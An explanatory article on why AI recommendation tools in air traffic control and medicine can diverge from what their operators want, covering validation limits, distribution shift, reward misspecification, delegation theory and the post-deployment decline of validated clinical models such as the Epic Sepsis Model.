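# When AI Recommendations Diverge from What the Operator Wants: Unforeseen Situations, Monitoring and Re-validation

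## What is an AI recommendation tool, and when is it misaligned with its operator?

An AI recommendation tool is a system that proposes an action, a ranking or a risk score to a person who can accept, change or reject it. For example, some hospitals have software that estimates before surgery how likely a tumour is to be malignant, and some courts have scores for the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation during the work and decides whether to follow it, such as the surgeon or the judge, not the organisation that bought the system. Developers test these tools before anyone relies on them, but a tool that has passed its tests can still recommend something its operator would reject for good reasons.

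In air traffic control, for example, an en-route controller guides aircraft through a block of airspace and keeps them apart. Trainees at NATS, the British air traffic control provider, learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to meet. The controller's screen shows a recommendation to turn one of them by 15 degrees, and the controller has seconds to respond.

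Westin, Borst and colleagues simulated this situation in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Controllers could accept the advised heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or have it climb or descend instead. One version of the experiment also let them reject the advice and move the other aircraft. Rejecting or changing a recommendation is an override.

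AI tools that recommend actions to air traffic controllers are still at the research stage. Carvell and colleagues point out that the tools now in operation flag conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest how to resolve the conflicts. The closest tool in service may be LORD, a display that the Maastricht control centre introduced in 2024. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes the idea behind it, which is that the screen marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict and the controller picks from the rest.

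### What the operator would choose

The designers built the simulated tool to avoid a loss of separation and to keep each aircraft close to its planned path. A turn of about 15 degrees would have done both. It would have left the aircraft 6 to 7 miles apart at their closest, which is legal, and added little extra flying.

A controller may still want 9 miles. The NATS course teaches that safe controlling means much more than meeting the minimum, and that the aircraft should stay apart even if the controller issues no further instruction. A wider margin also leaves room for a pilot who turns late. However, it lengthens the route and adds some delay, and Zou and colleagues treat this trade-off between delay and separation as something a designer has to set explicitly. Other preferences are harder to put into numbers. Controllers expect standard traffic flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that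 look natural, and *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) calls it extremely challenging to encode such style preferences in the cost function that an optimising program minimises.

Operator preference is what the operator would choose in a given situation if well informed, including how they would trade one goal against another. Misalignment here means a gap between the recommendation and that preference in a particular situation. If a controller misreads the screen and rejects a turn they would have accepted on a second look, they have disagreed with the tool, but the tool was not misaligned with them, because they were not well informed when they rejected it. Conformance is a looser notion that describes how closely a recommendation matches the way a particular operator would solve the problem, including their habits and mistakes.

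Researchers define "misaligned" differently. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, call two parties misaligned only when their true preferences differ, regardless of any errors either makes in acting on them. They add that some misalignment is unavoidable when one tool serves many people, because people's preferences differ. For example, a 7-mile margin that suits one controller will seem tight to another.

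### How developers validate a tool

Validation tests whether a tool meets stated requirements before anyone uses it. The tests represent the deployment context, which is the conditions in which the tool will work: the cases, data, equipment, procedures, people and goals. Besides the patients, a hospital's deployment context includes clinical workflows, documentation habits and the configuration of information systems, any of which can change while the model stays the same (Kopanitsa, 2026, *Validation is not enough*).

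Developers usually first test a prediction tool on data they held back from training. This internal validation shows whether the model learned something reproducible or merely memorised its examples. Temporal validation uses later data from the same site, while geographic validation uses data from another site, where the scanners, referral habits and patients may all be different. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) treats even a good result at another site as a snapshot of one place, one period and one population. How well tools then perform in daily use is a separate empirical question.

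Developers turn to simulation when good performance is hard to reduce to a number. Carvell and colleagues adapted the examination that NATS sets its trainees. Developers could run about 30 practice exercises, while the examination exercises stayed hidden. An instructor watched the software control traffic in three half-hour runs and graded it on a four-point scale for competencies such as safety and planning. A certified assessor then judged the written reports together. Because the software controlled the traffic itself, the examination measures whether it controls well, but not what happens when it advises a controller who has their own views. Testing that requires the operator to sit at the screen and respond, as in the heading experiment.

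Validation of tools that output a probability mostly measures two different things. One is discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to people who have the condition than to people who do not. Its standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

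A tool is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should turn out to have the condition. Checking calibration requires outcome labels, which are later records of what was true or what happened.

A model can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing every risk from a cancer model by 100. The ranking of patients does not change, so neither does the AUROC, but a woman whose risk was 80% now appears to have a risk of 0.8%, and nobody would advise major surgery. Conversely, if half of all patients have the disease and a model gives every patient a risk of 50%, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two patients apart.

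### When the data change

A validation result holds for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a tool and the data the tool receives in use. Here, X is what the tool receives about a case, and Y is the outcome it predicts. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) reduces the many kinds of shift in the literature to three.

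The cases can change, which changes the distribution of inputs, P(X). One example is a model that researchers developed on adults and then applied to children.

The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can change. For example, family doctors refer patients to secondary care when they suspect a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Clots are therefore far more common among the patients used to build a model in secondary care than among those a family doctor would use it on.

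The relation between case and outcome, P(Y|X), can change too, so that the same case has a different right answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy cloudiness on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and Covid-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Some definitions require everything else to stay fixed while one of these quantities changes. Wan and colleagues drop that condition because in practice several change at once. The distinction still matters when repairing the model. If only the frequency has changed and someone knows the new figure, adjusting the model's baseline may be enough. If the relation has changed, the model has to relearn it from new cases, and it may not be possible to tell from the data alone that the relation has changed.

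None of the three describes a change in what people want. If a control centre decides after a near miss that 6 miles is too close, the traffic, the frequency of conflicts and the geometry of a 15-degree turn stay the same. The tool's predictions remain as good as they were on the day of the test, but its recommendations no longer match what the centre wants.

### Three reasons for the same override

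Suppose the controller changes the advised 15 degrees to 20. The log records the five-degree change but not the reason for it, and there are three quite different possibilities.

An operator may disagree with a recommendation because the tool is factually wrong. For example, the wind may have shifted so that two aircraft would pass 4 miles apart instead of 6.5, or the controller may have heard something on the radio that never reached the software. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes this problem for judges who receive a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The tool's prediction is a function of recorded facts alone, f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for things the judge can see and the tool cannot, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise. A well-calibrated tool can therefore be wrong about a particular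 defendant, because a 20% risk may be correct for the group of people with the same recorded facts but far off for this one. The remedy is to improve the prediction through better or additional inputs, recalibration or retraining.

The tool's forecast can also be correct while its goal differs from the controller's. The aircraft would pass 6.5 miles apart, as predicted, but the controller wants 9. Better forecasting won't resolve this disagreement. Somebody has to change the tool's objective or let the controller set the margin.

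In some medical decisions, the operator's goal can be expressed as a single number, the level of risk at which to act. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps a surgeon choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman whose tumour is malignant and H the harm of it to a woman whose tumour is benign. At probability p, advanced surgery is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, which experts often recommend. But Van Calster and colleagues report in their guidance on performance measures that clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon with a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary major operations for each malignant tumour treated, while one with a 40% threshold accepts up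 to three for every two. If a patient's estimated risk is 20%, a tool set at 10% recommends advanced surgery, but a surgeon whose threshold is 40% prefers conservative surgery, even if the surgeon agrees that the estimate is exactly right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude that choosing a threshold for "high risk" in the courts is a normative matter, not an empirical one.

The operator may also be mistaken or inconsistent. Perhaps the controller misjudged the angle, or would have accepted the same turn an hour earlier. In the judges' case, this is the noise term, which includes fatigue and the effect of a defendant's manner in court. Song and colleagues give the example of a driver named Alice, who picks her favourite of three routes nine times out of ten and otherwise confuses it with her second choice, though her preference has not changed. A clearer display, training or a moment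 to check helps in these cases. Changing the tool to match such overrides would copy the error into it, and Westin and colleagues note that a model of one controller's choices is only as robust as that controller is consistent.

It is hard to tell from a record of decisions whether an operator disagreed with the tool's prediction or had a different aim. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. A judge who jails a defendant whom the tool rated low-risk may have predicted a crime, or may have agreed with the tool's estimate but thought that the offence deserved prison. The recorded decision is the same in both cases. Waiting for the outcome often does not help, because once an air traffic controller has widened an aircraft's turn, nobody can observe how close it would have come to another aircraft. Separating the two explanations takes extra evidence, such as the operator's own estimate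 recorded with the decision, or the same case presented twice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a common definition of appropriate reliance on AI advice, which is people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination." This definition works where advice is simply correct or incorrect. It fits the surgeon with the 40% threshold badly, because a study that scored the tool's advice as correct would count a considered difference in values as under-reliance.

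### Whose preference counts

The operator usually acts for someone else. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* describes algorithms that recommend whichever treatment gives the longest life expectancy, even though the patient may prefer the least painful one. A doctor who overrides such a recommendation on the patient's behalf is doing the job properly.

Operators also have interests of their own. *Aligning incentives* gives the example of a tool that flags a pregnant woman or new mother as being at high risk of depression. The obstetrician then has to spend time, often unpaid, directing her to help, when that time could have gone to other patients. Dismissing the alert might suit the doctor but harm the woman. Employers have further aims. An air traffic control provider, for example, wants shorter routes and fewer delays, which can conflict with a controller's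 wish for a wide margin. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that health models tend to build in one party's view without making the trade-off visible.

The public also has a stake, which it sometimes expresses through legislation. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly because the legislature wanted to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. A judge who believes that punishment should depend on the seriousness of the crime will often override the score, even while agreeing with its estimate of the offender's risk. Tuning the tool to that judge's decisions would align it with its operator but defeat the legislature's purpose.

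## Why can testing before deployment not cover every situation?

Suppose a tool that advises air traffic controllers handles 3,000 test conflicts without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in 3,000 tests would be (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the tool fails in at most about one case in 1,000.

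In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use a shortcut for this calculation. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is 3/n. After 60 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can rule out a rate above 5%, but not a rate of 4%.

The rarer the failure, the more tests it takes to rule it out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the calculation for tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. About 300 independent trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1%, so modest test sets give some evidence about common failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that by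 testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. The examination that Carvell and colleagues adapted from NATS has three runs, which would rule out only failure rates above 63% per run even if all three were free of failures. Three runs are still very few even though an instructor's grades carry more information than a pass or a fail.

### Situations that were not in the tests

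The 0.1% limit applies only if the test cases resemble the cases in use. Kaur lists this as a separate requirement from having enough tests, and a large sample does not make up for unrepresentative cases. If a kind of situation absent from the tests makes up 2% of the tool's use, and the tool fails in half of those cases, these failures alone give it a failure rate of 1%, ten times the limit that the developer correctly calculated for the tested cases.

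More tests of the old kind would not have helped. A second tool that handled the new situation perfectly and did equally well on everything else would have the same test record as this one, whether there were 3,000 tests or three million. But this tool's failure rate in use is 1% and the other's would be 0%, so any single estimate based on that record is wrong by at least half a percentage point for one of them.

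A situation that is merely rare in the tests causes almost the same problem. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Let ε be the situation's share of the tests, δ its share of use, L the amount by which the system does worse in it, and m the number of tests. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that m tests never include the situation. If a situation turns up on average once in 10,000 tests, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests never include it.

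This is a worst case because it assumes that the system's behaviour elsewhere is no guide to its behaviour in snow. In practice, a car that copes with heavy rain will probably cope better with snow than one that does not. But that is a judgement about how the car works, and it cannot be inferred from the number of clean tests.

### When the tests do not settle the goal

The failures discussed so far are ones everyone would recognize, such as two aircraft passing too close. But even when all the tool's predictions are right, the tests may not establish how it should weigh one goal against another.

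Each sector of airspace has its own controller, and some ways of resolving a conflict require a call to the controller next door. Suppose the tool gives each option a penalty of d + w × c and recommends the option with the lowest penalty. Here d is the added distance in miles, c is the number of calls, and w is the number of miles one call counts for. In the test scenarios no option needed a call, so c was always zero and the penalty was d. Every value of w would therefore have produced the same recommendations and test score, even a negative one, which would make the tool favour options that need calls.

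In use, the tool meets a conflict with these two options:

| Option | Added distance | Calls | Cost to the tool (w = 0) | Cost to the operator (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 miles | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 7 miles | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The tool recommends A and the operator prefers B. They differ only over what a call is worth.

One test with these two options would have shown the problem, but not the exact weight the operator gives to a call. Choosing B shows only that avoiding a call is worth more than 1.5 miles to the operator. If the same operator then accepts one call to cut a detour from 8 miles to 5, avoiding a call is worth less than 3 miles, so the weight is between 1.5 and 3 miles. Each further scenario narrows the range if the weight stays constant, but it may change, since calling an overloaded colleague is worse than calling one on a quiet night. Such tests also depend on someone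 having thought to consider calls.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a system to account for this gap. In its example, a designer expects her robot to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, to favour short routes and avoid grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered, and may drive straight through it if it takes the formula literally. The paper suggests treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, but only for the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

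The inference has two steps. First, it assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are thinking about. If a designer's true weights are w*, the probability that she states the weights w̃ is proportional to exp(βU). U is the value, judged by w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment, and β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. The second step uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the stated weights to the true ones:

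P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(βU) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up exp(βU) over all the rewards the designer could have stated. Dividing by it prevents the inference from favouring weights that would give every behaviour a high reward.

In the air traffic example, every possible stated objective leads to zero calls in the test scenarios. The weight on calls is multiplied by zero in both U and Z, so it affects neither. If the system started with no assumed link between the two weights, the developer's stated objective leaves its uncertainty about the weight on calls unchanged, however many scenarios the developer used.

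The system then has to act on that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case across the plausible weights. If a call could plausibly count as anything from 0 to 5 miles, option A counts as 4 to 14 miles and option B as 7, so a cautious tool recommends B. That suits this operator, but one who does not mind calls would fly three extra miles for no benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness: a robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. They suggest that asking the designer will be important.

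In simulated grid worlds, the method reliably kept the robot out of lava when the terrain types were simple labelled inputs. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The inference could then use only those labels, which made it harder to work out what the stated reward left uncertain. The true objective also has to be among the candidates. If the software has no data on which options need a call, no candidate can include a weight on calls. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as evidence of the true objective. This helps to the extent that the environments differ in the right ways. Even a perfect inference recovers only what the designer wanted, and the operator may want something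 else.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance, but real contracts almost never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

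Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons why contracts are incomplete to reasons why a system's stated objective is incomplete. Any of these reasons could explain the missing weight on calls. The developers may not have thought of calls, or may have judged them too rare to justify the engineering effort. They may have had no way to measure how much a call burdens the controller who receives it. Or they may have put off the decision until they had feedback from real use, as parties to a contract sometimes plan to renegotiate. Only the first is an oversight, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about large language models, because nobody can specify the right reward for every possible input and output.

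The economics also suggests that leaving something out of a measure can do active harm. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect the teaching that the tests don't measure. Likewise, a tool that counts miles and ignores calls will choose a route that needs any number of calls if it saves a mile, and the better the tool is at finding short routes, the more often it will find ones that depend on calls.

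People usually cope with incomplete contracts by filling the gaps themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. The contract does not mention vases, but if one is in the way, the worker walks round it, because anyone would expect to be blamed for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn.

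A recommendation tool has a simpler safeguard, because the operator can fill the gap by rejecting option A. This is an advantage over a system that acts alone, but it depends on the operator noticing the two calls in the few seconds available.

### Equal scores, different models

Tests can leave both the goal and the model's predictions on new data uncertain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. If those models behave differently on other data, it matters which one is chosen, but the test scores provide no basis for choosing.

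The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 days, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But under the standard equations, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second, a difference that would matter to a hospital planner.

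D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medical models of the time. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that set some of the starting values. The copies performed almost identically on the standard test, but their AUROCs varied significantly more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. Two copies with near-identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data had clearly different calibration on the fifth.

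The researchers also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using data on about 700,000 patients. Doctors tend to order blood tests at certain times and in certain combinations, and a model can learn these habits as well as signs of the patient's condition. The researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Accuracy fell by different amounts in different versions. In two versions that differed only in their random starting point, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients. If a hospital reorganised its ward rounds and blood tests were ordered at different times as a result, the model's performance could therefore depend on which version the hospital had bought.

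Underspecification differs from a flaw that any accurate model would tend to learn from the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and a model trained on such photographs learns to associate ink with cancer. Retraining it on the same photographs would not help. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models may not have the flaw, so a developer who knows what to look for can choose one with little or no loss of accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day predicted just as well on the standard test.

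D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests as a remedy, each checking a specific requirement such as stable performance on a new camera. A result for one trained model does not automatically hold for the next version trained by the same procedure. In their experiments, models that did well on one stress test often did no better than average on another. Stress tests therefore help only with the variations that somebody thought to test, which is the same limit as with the missing calls.

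### Delegating every decision, or only some

If tests can't cover everything, it matters how much alignment an operator needs before relying on a tool. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of a person, the principal, who considers handing decisions to an agent such as an AI system. The principal is unsure of the agent's beliefs and aims but can assign probabilities to both.

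Universal delegation is a very strict condition. For every possible set of options, the principal must expect the agent's choice to be at least as good, by the principal's own values, as any option the principal could pick alone. When the two share the same values, this holds only if the principal totally trusts the agent's beliefs. This means that if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must also expect it to be at least t.

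When the principal and agent may have different values, the main theorem gives a stricter condition. Universal delegation is rational if and only if, whenever the principal would strictly prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent has the same preference. In effect, learning this must bring the principal to agree with the agent about everything.

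The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also assumes that there are two outcomes the principal does not value equally, and that an agent indifferent between two options might choose either. Finally, it assumes that for any two options and any event, there is a third option that works like the first if the event happens and like the second if it does not. The proof relies heavily on this last assumption to build, from a single disagreement, a choice in which nothing else matters, so delegating that choice makes the principal worse off. The air traffic example does not need this construction, because options A and B are already such a choice.

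Real AI systems do not maximise expected utility so neatly, and Herrmann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. The result also does not measure how serious a disagreement is. A difference worth one mile rules out universal delegation, just as a difference over whether to risk a collision does. "Near-perfect alignment" is needed to guarantee that delegation is never worse for any choice, and few operators need that guarantee.

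Delegating a limited class of decisions requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues imagine an adviser who gives a 60% chance of rain when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. The principal knows this but has no other information, and will face one bet on rain at unknown odds. Letting the adviser decide is never worse for the principal than deciding alone, and at middling odds it is much better. Yet when the adviser says 60%, the principal would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and the adviser would refuse.

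The controller is in a similar position. As long as no option needs a call, the tool and the operator rank every option in the same order, even if they value calls very differently. Some disagreement may be acceptable. Suppose the tool saves an average of half a mile in 98% of conflicts, and in the other 2% makes a choice between A and B that is as bad for this operator as an extra mile. Following the tool then saves 0.49 miles per conflict and loses the equivalent of 0.02. If the rare cases ended in a loss of separation instead, the result would be very different.

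These results apply most directly to an operator who follows the tool's recommendations without checking them. An operator who can spot and reject the bad ones needs even less alignment from the tool.

### Does it help to declare the conditions of use?

One reply is that developers don't need to test every situation. They can declare the conditions in which the tool may be used, test it thoroughly within them, and forbid its use elsewhere. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which for an automatic train might include types of track, signals, weather and obstacles. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes certifying a system only if the upper limit on its failure rate across the domain is below a level society has agreed to accept.

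The reply is largely right, and the theory of delegation supports it. The reply replaces an impossible demand with one a developer can try to meet, but several problems remain inside the domain.

Test results depend on how often each situation occurs in the test, and testers may not know how often it will occur in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold to a customer who was promised 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany, the true figure is 90.7%. Both testers stayed within the software's domain. They could have reweighted their results only if they knew the real proportions, which can change after deployment.

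A declaration can also omit whatever the tests omitted. Developers who did not think of calls to the next sector would have declared something like "two aircraft, level flight, no storms", and the conflict between A and B would have met those conditions. Permitting only situations like those tested is safer, but every conflict is new in some respect, so someone must decide which differences matter. If the developers do think of calls, they can exclude every conflict in which an option needs one. This removes the disagreement, but the controller loses the tool's help in those conflicts, which may be the ones where the controller is busiest.

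A person or system also has to detect when the declared conditions no longer hold, which is a separate technical problem. Using the tool may also change the cases it is used on. Declared conditions usually describe the traffic, the weather or the patients, but not what the operator is trying to achieve. The control centre that wanted a wider margin after a near miss would still be within its declared conditions, even though its aim had changed.

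## How do validated tools perform once they are in use?

Kopanitsa measured how four validated AI systems performed in a large healthcare organisation, using records from the 18 to 24 months after each went into service. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds or intended use during that time, so any change in performance had to come from their surroundings.

System A estimates whether a hospital patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. System C supports diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days. All four had met their validation criteria.

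Kopanitsa measured discrimination by AUROC and calibration mainly by the calibration slope. This is the slope of a line fitted to observed risks against predicted risks, and is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
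|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened before AUROC did. The two measures have different scales, so a fall of 0.13 in the calibration slope can't be compared directly with a fall of 0.01 in AUROC. But in System A's first six months, the confidence interval for the slope no longer overlapped the validation interval, while the two intervals for AUROC still did. System D was an exception, losing 0.03 of AUROC in the first six months and 0.07 overall, the largest fall of the four systems, while its calibration held up best. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have been slow to notice the trouble with Systems A and B, but monitoring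 only calibration might have delayed detection of the trouble with System D.

How much a loss of calibration matters depends on where the operator's threshold lies. In its later period, System A had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers describe the same fitted line, then

log-odds of the outcome = −0.36 + 0.71 × predicted log-odds

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). By this formula, patients whom the tool gave an 80% risk really had a risk of about 65%, and those it gave 5% really had about 8%. At 20% the tool was still almost exactly right. A ward that acts on every risk above 20% would therefore pick out much the same patients as before, but a ward that reserves some scarce treatment for risks above 80% would start giving it to patients who fall well short of that.

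### Changes in the work, not the patients

Changes in patient demographics seem to have had little to do with the decline in calibration. Kopanitsa tested which changes were associated with a falling calibration slope, using standardised coefficients in which 0 means no association. The coefficients for demographic shifts were between −0.03 and −0.06, indistinguishable from chance in every system. Those for missing inputs were −0.42 in System A, −0.38 in System B, and just over −0.2 in Systems C and D. Late data was also associated with a falling slope in every system except C. In System D, the strongest association was with changes in which inputs were available. Changes in how common the outcome was had a modest association in Systems A and B.

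In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. Suppose a busy ward starts entering blood pressures at the end of a round instead of at the bedside. The patients are as ill as before and the nurses measure the same things, but the tool now makes its estimate without the latest reading. This is a distribution shift in which P(X) has changed because the recording has changed. Hospital staff may not think of it as a change to their AI system. They can count missing and late inputs before any outcome is known, so the counts can also serve as warning signals.

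These are associations in a single organisation, and a common cause could explain both the missing data and the poor calibration. Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so nobody can compare the results with other hospitals' experience of the same products. The study also excluded tools that were retrained or adjusted during the period, which makes the comparison cleaner but means the figures don't describe tools that a hospital maintains.

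A tool's measured performance can also decline because the tool is effective. If System A's warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early enough to avoid intensive care, the useful warning appears in the records as an overestimate. This would lower the observed risk mainly among patients with high scores, the group whose risk System A overestimates according to the formula above. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it, so some of the apparent decline may be due to successful treatment.

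### The Epic Sepsis Model

Many US hospitals keep their patient records in software sold by Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

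Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). At their alert threshold, the model flagged only a third of the hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, 2026), and only about one in eight of those with an alert involved sepsis.

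This gap is between two evaluations, whereas the decline that Kopanitsa measured was between two periods at one hospital. Part of the gap arises because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team looked for its clinical onset. A member of the team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and "not the one that is clinically meaningful." The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards may be accurate but is of little use.

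Later evaluations of the same version gave similar results. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. But a tool does not have to do worse when people other than its developer evaluate it. Patel and colleagues also pooled seven studies of Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether ward patients will get seriously worse, and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own results.

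Epic responded to the Michigan evaluation by saying that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses" (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This is a fair point about goals, since bedside staff may tolerate fewer false alarms than a team that reviews alerts full time. However, the model was already missing two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms at the expense of more missed cases, but it does not improve the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

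Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in real time, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

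The new version still raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients turned out to have sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

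Ordinary hospital routines affect this version too. Epic recommends disregarding its scores in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, because they are unreliable without one. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour, before a blood count had come back, compared with 10% at Emory. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of the AUROC, so it covers only patients for whom the tool could give a usable score.

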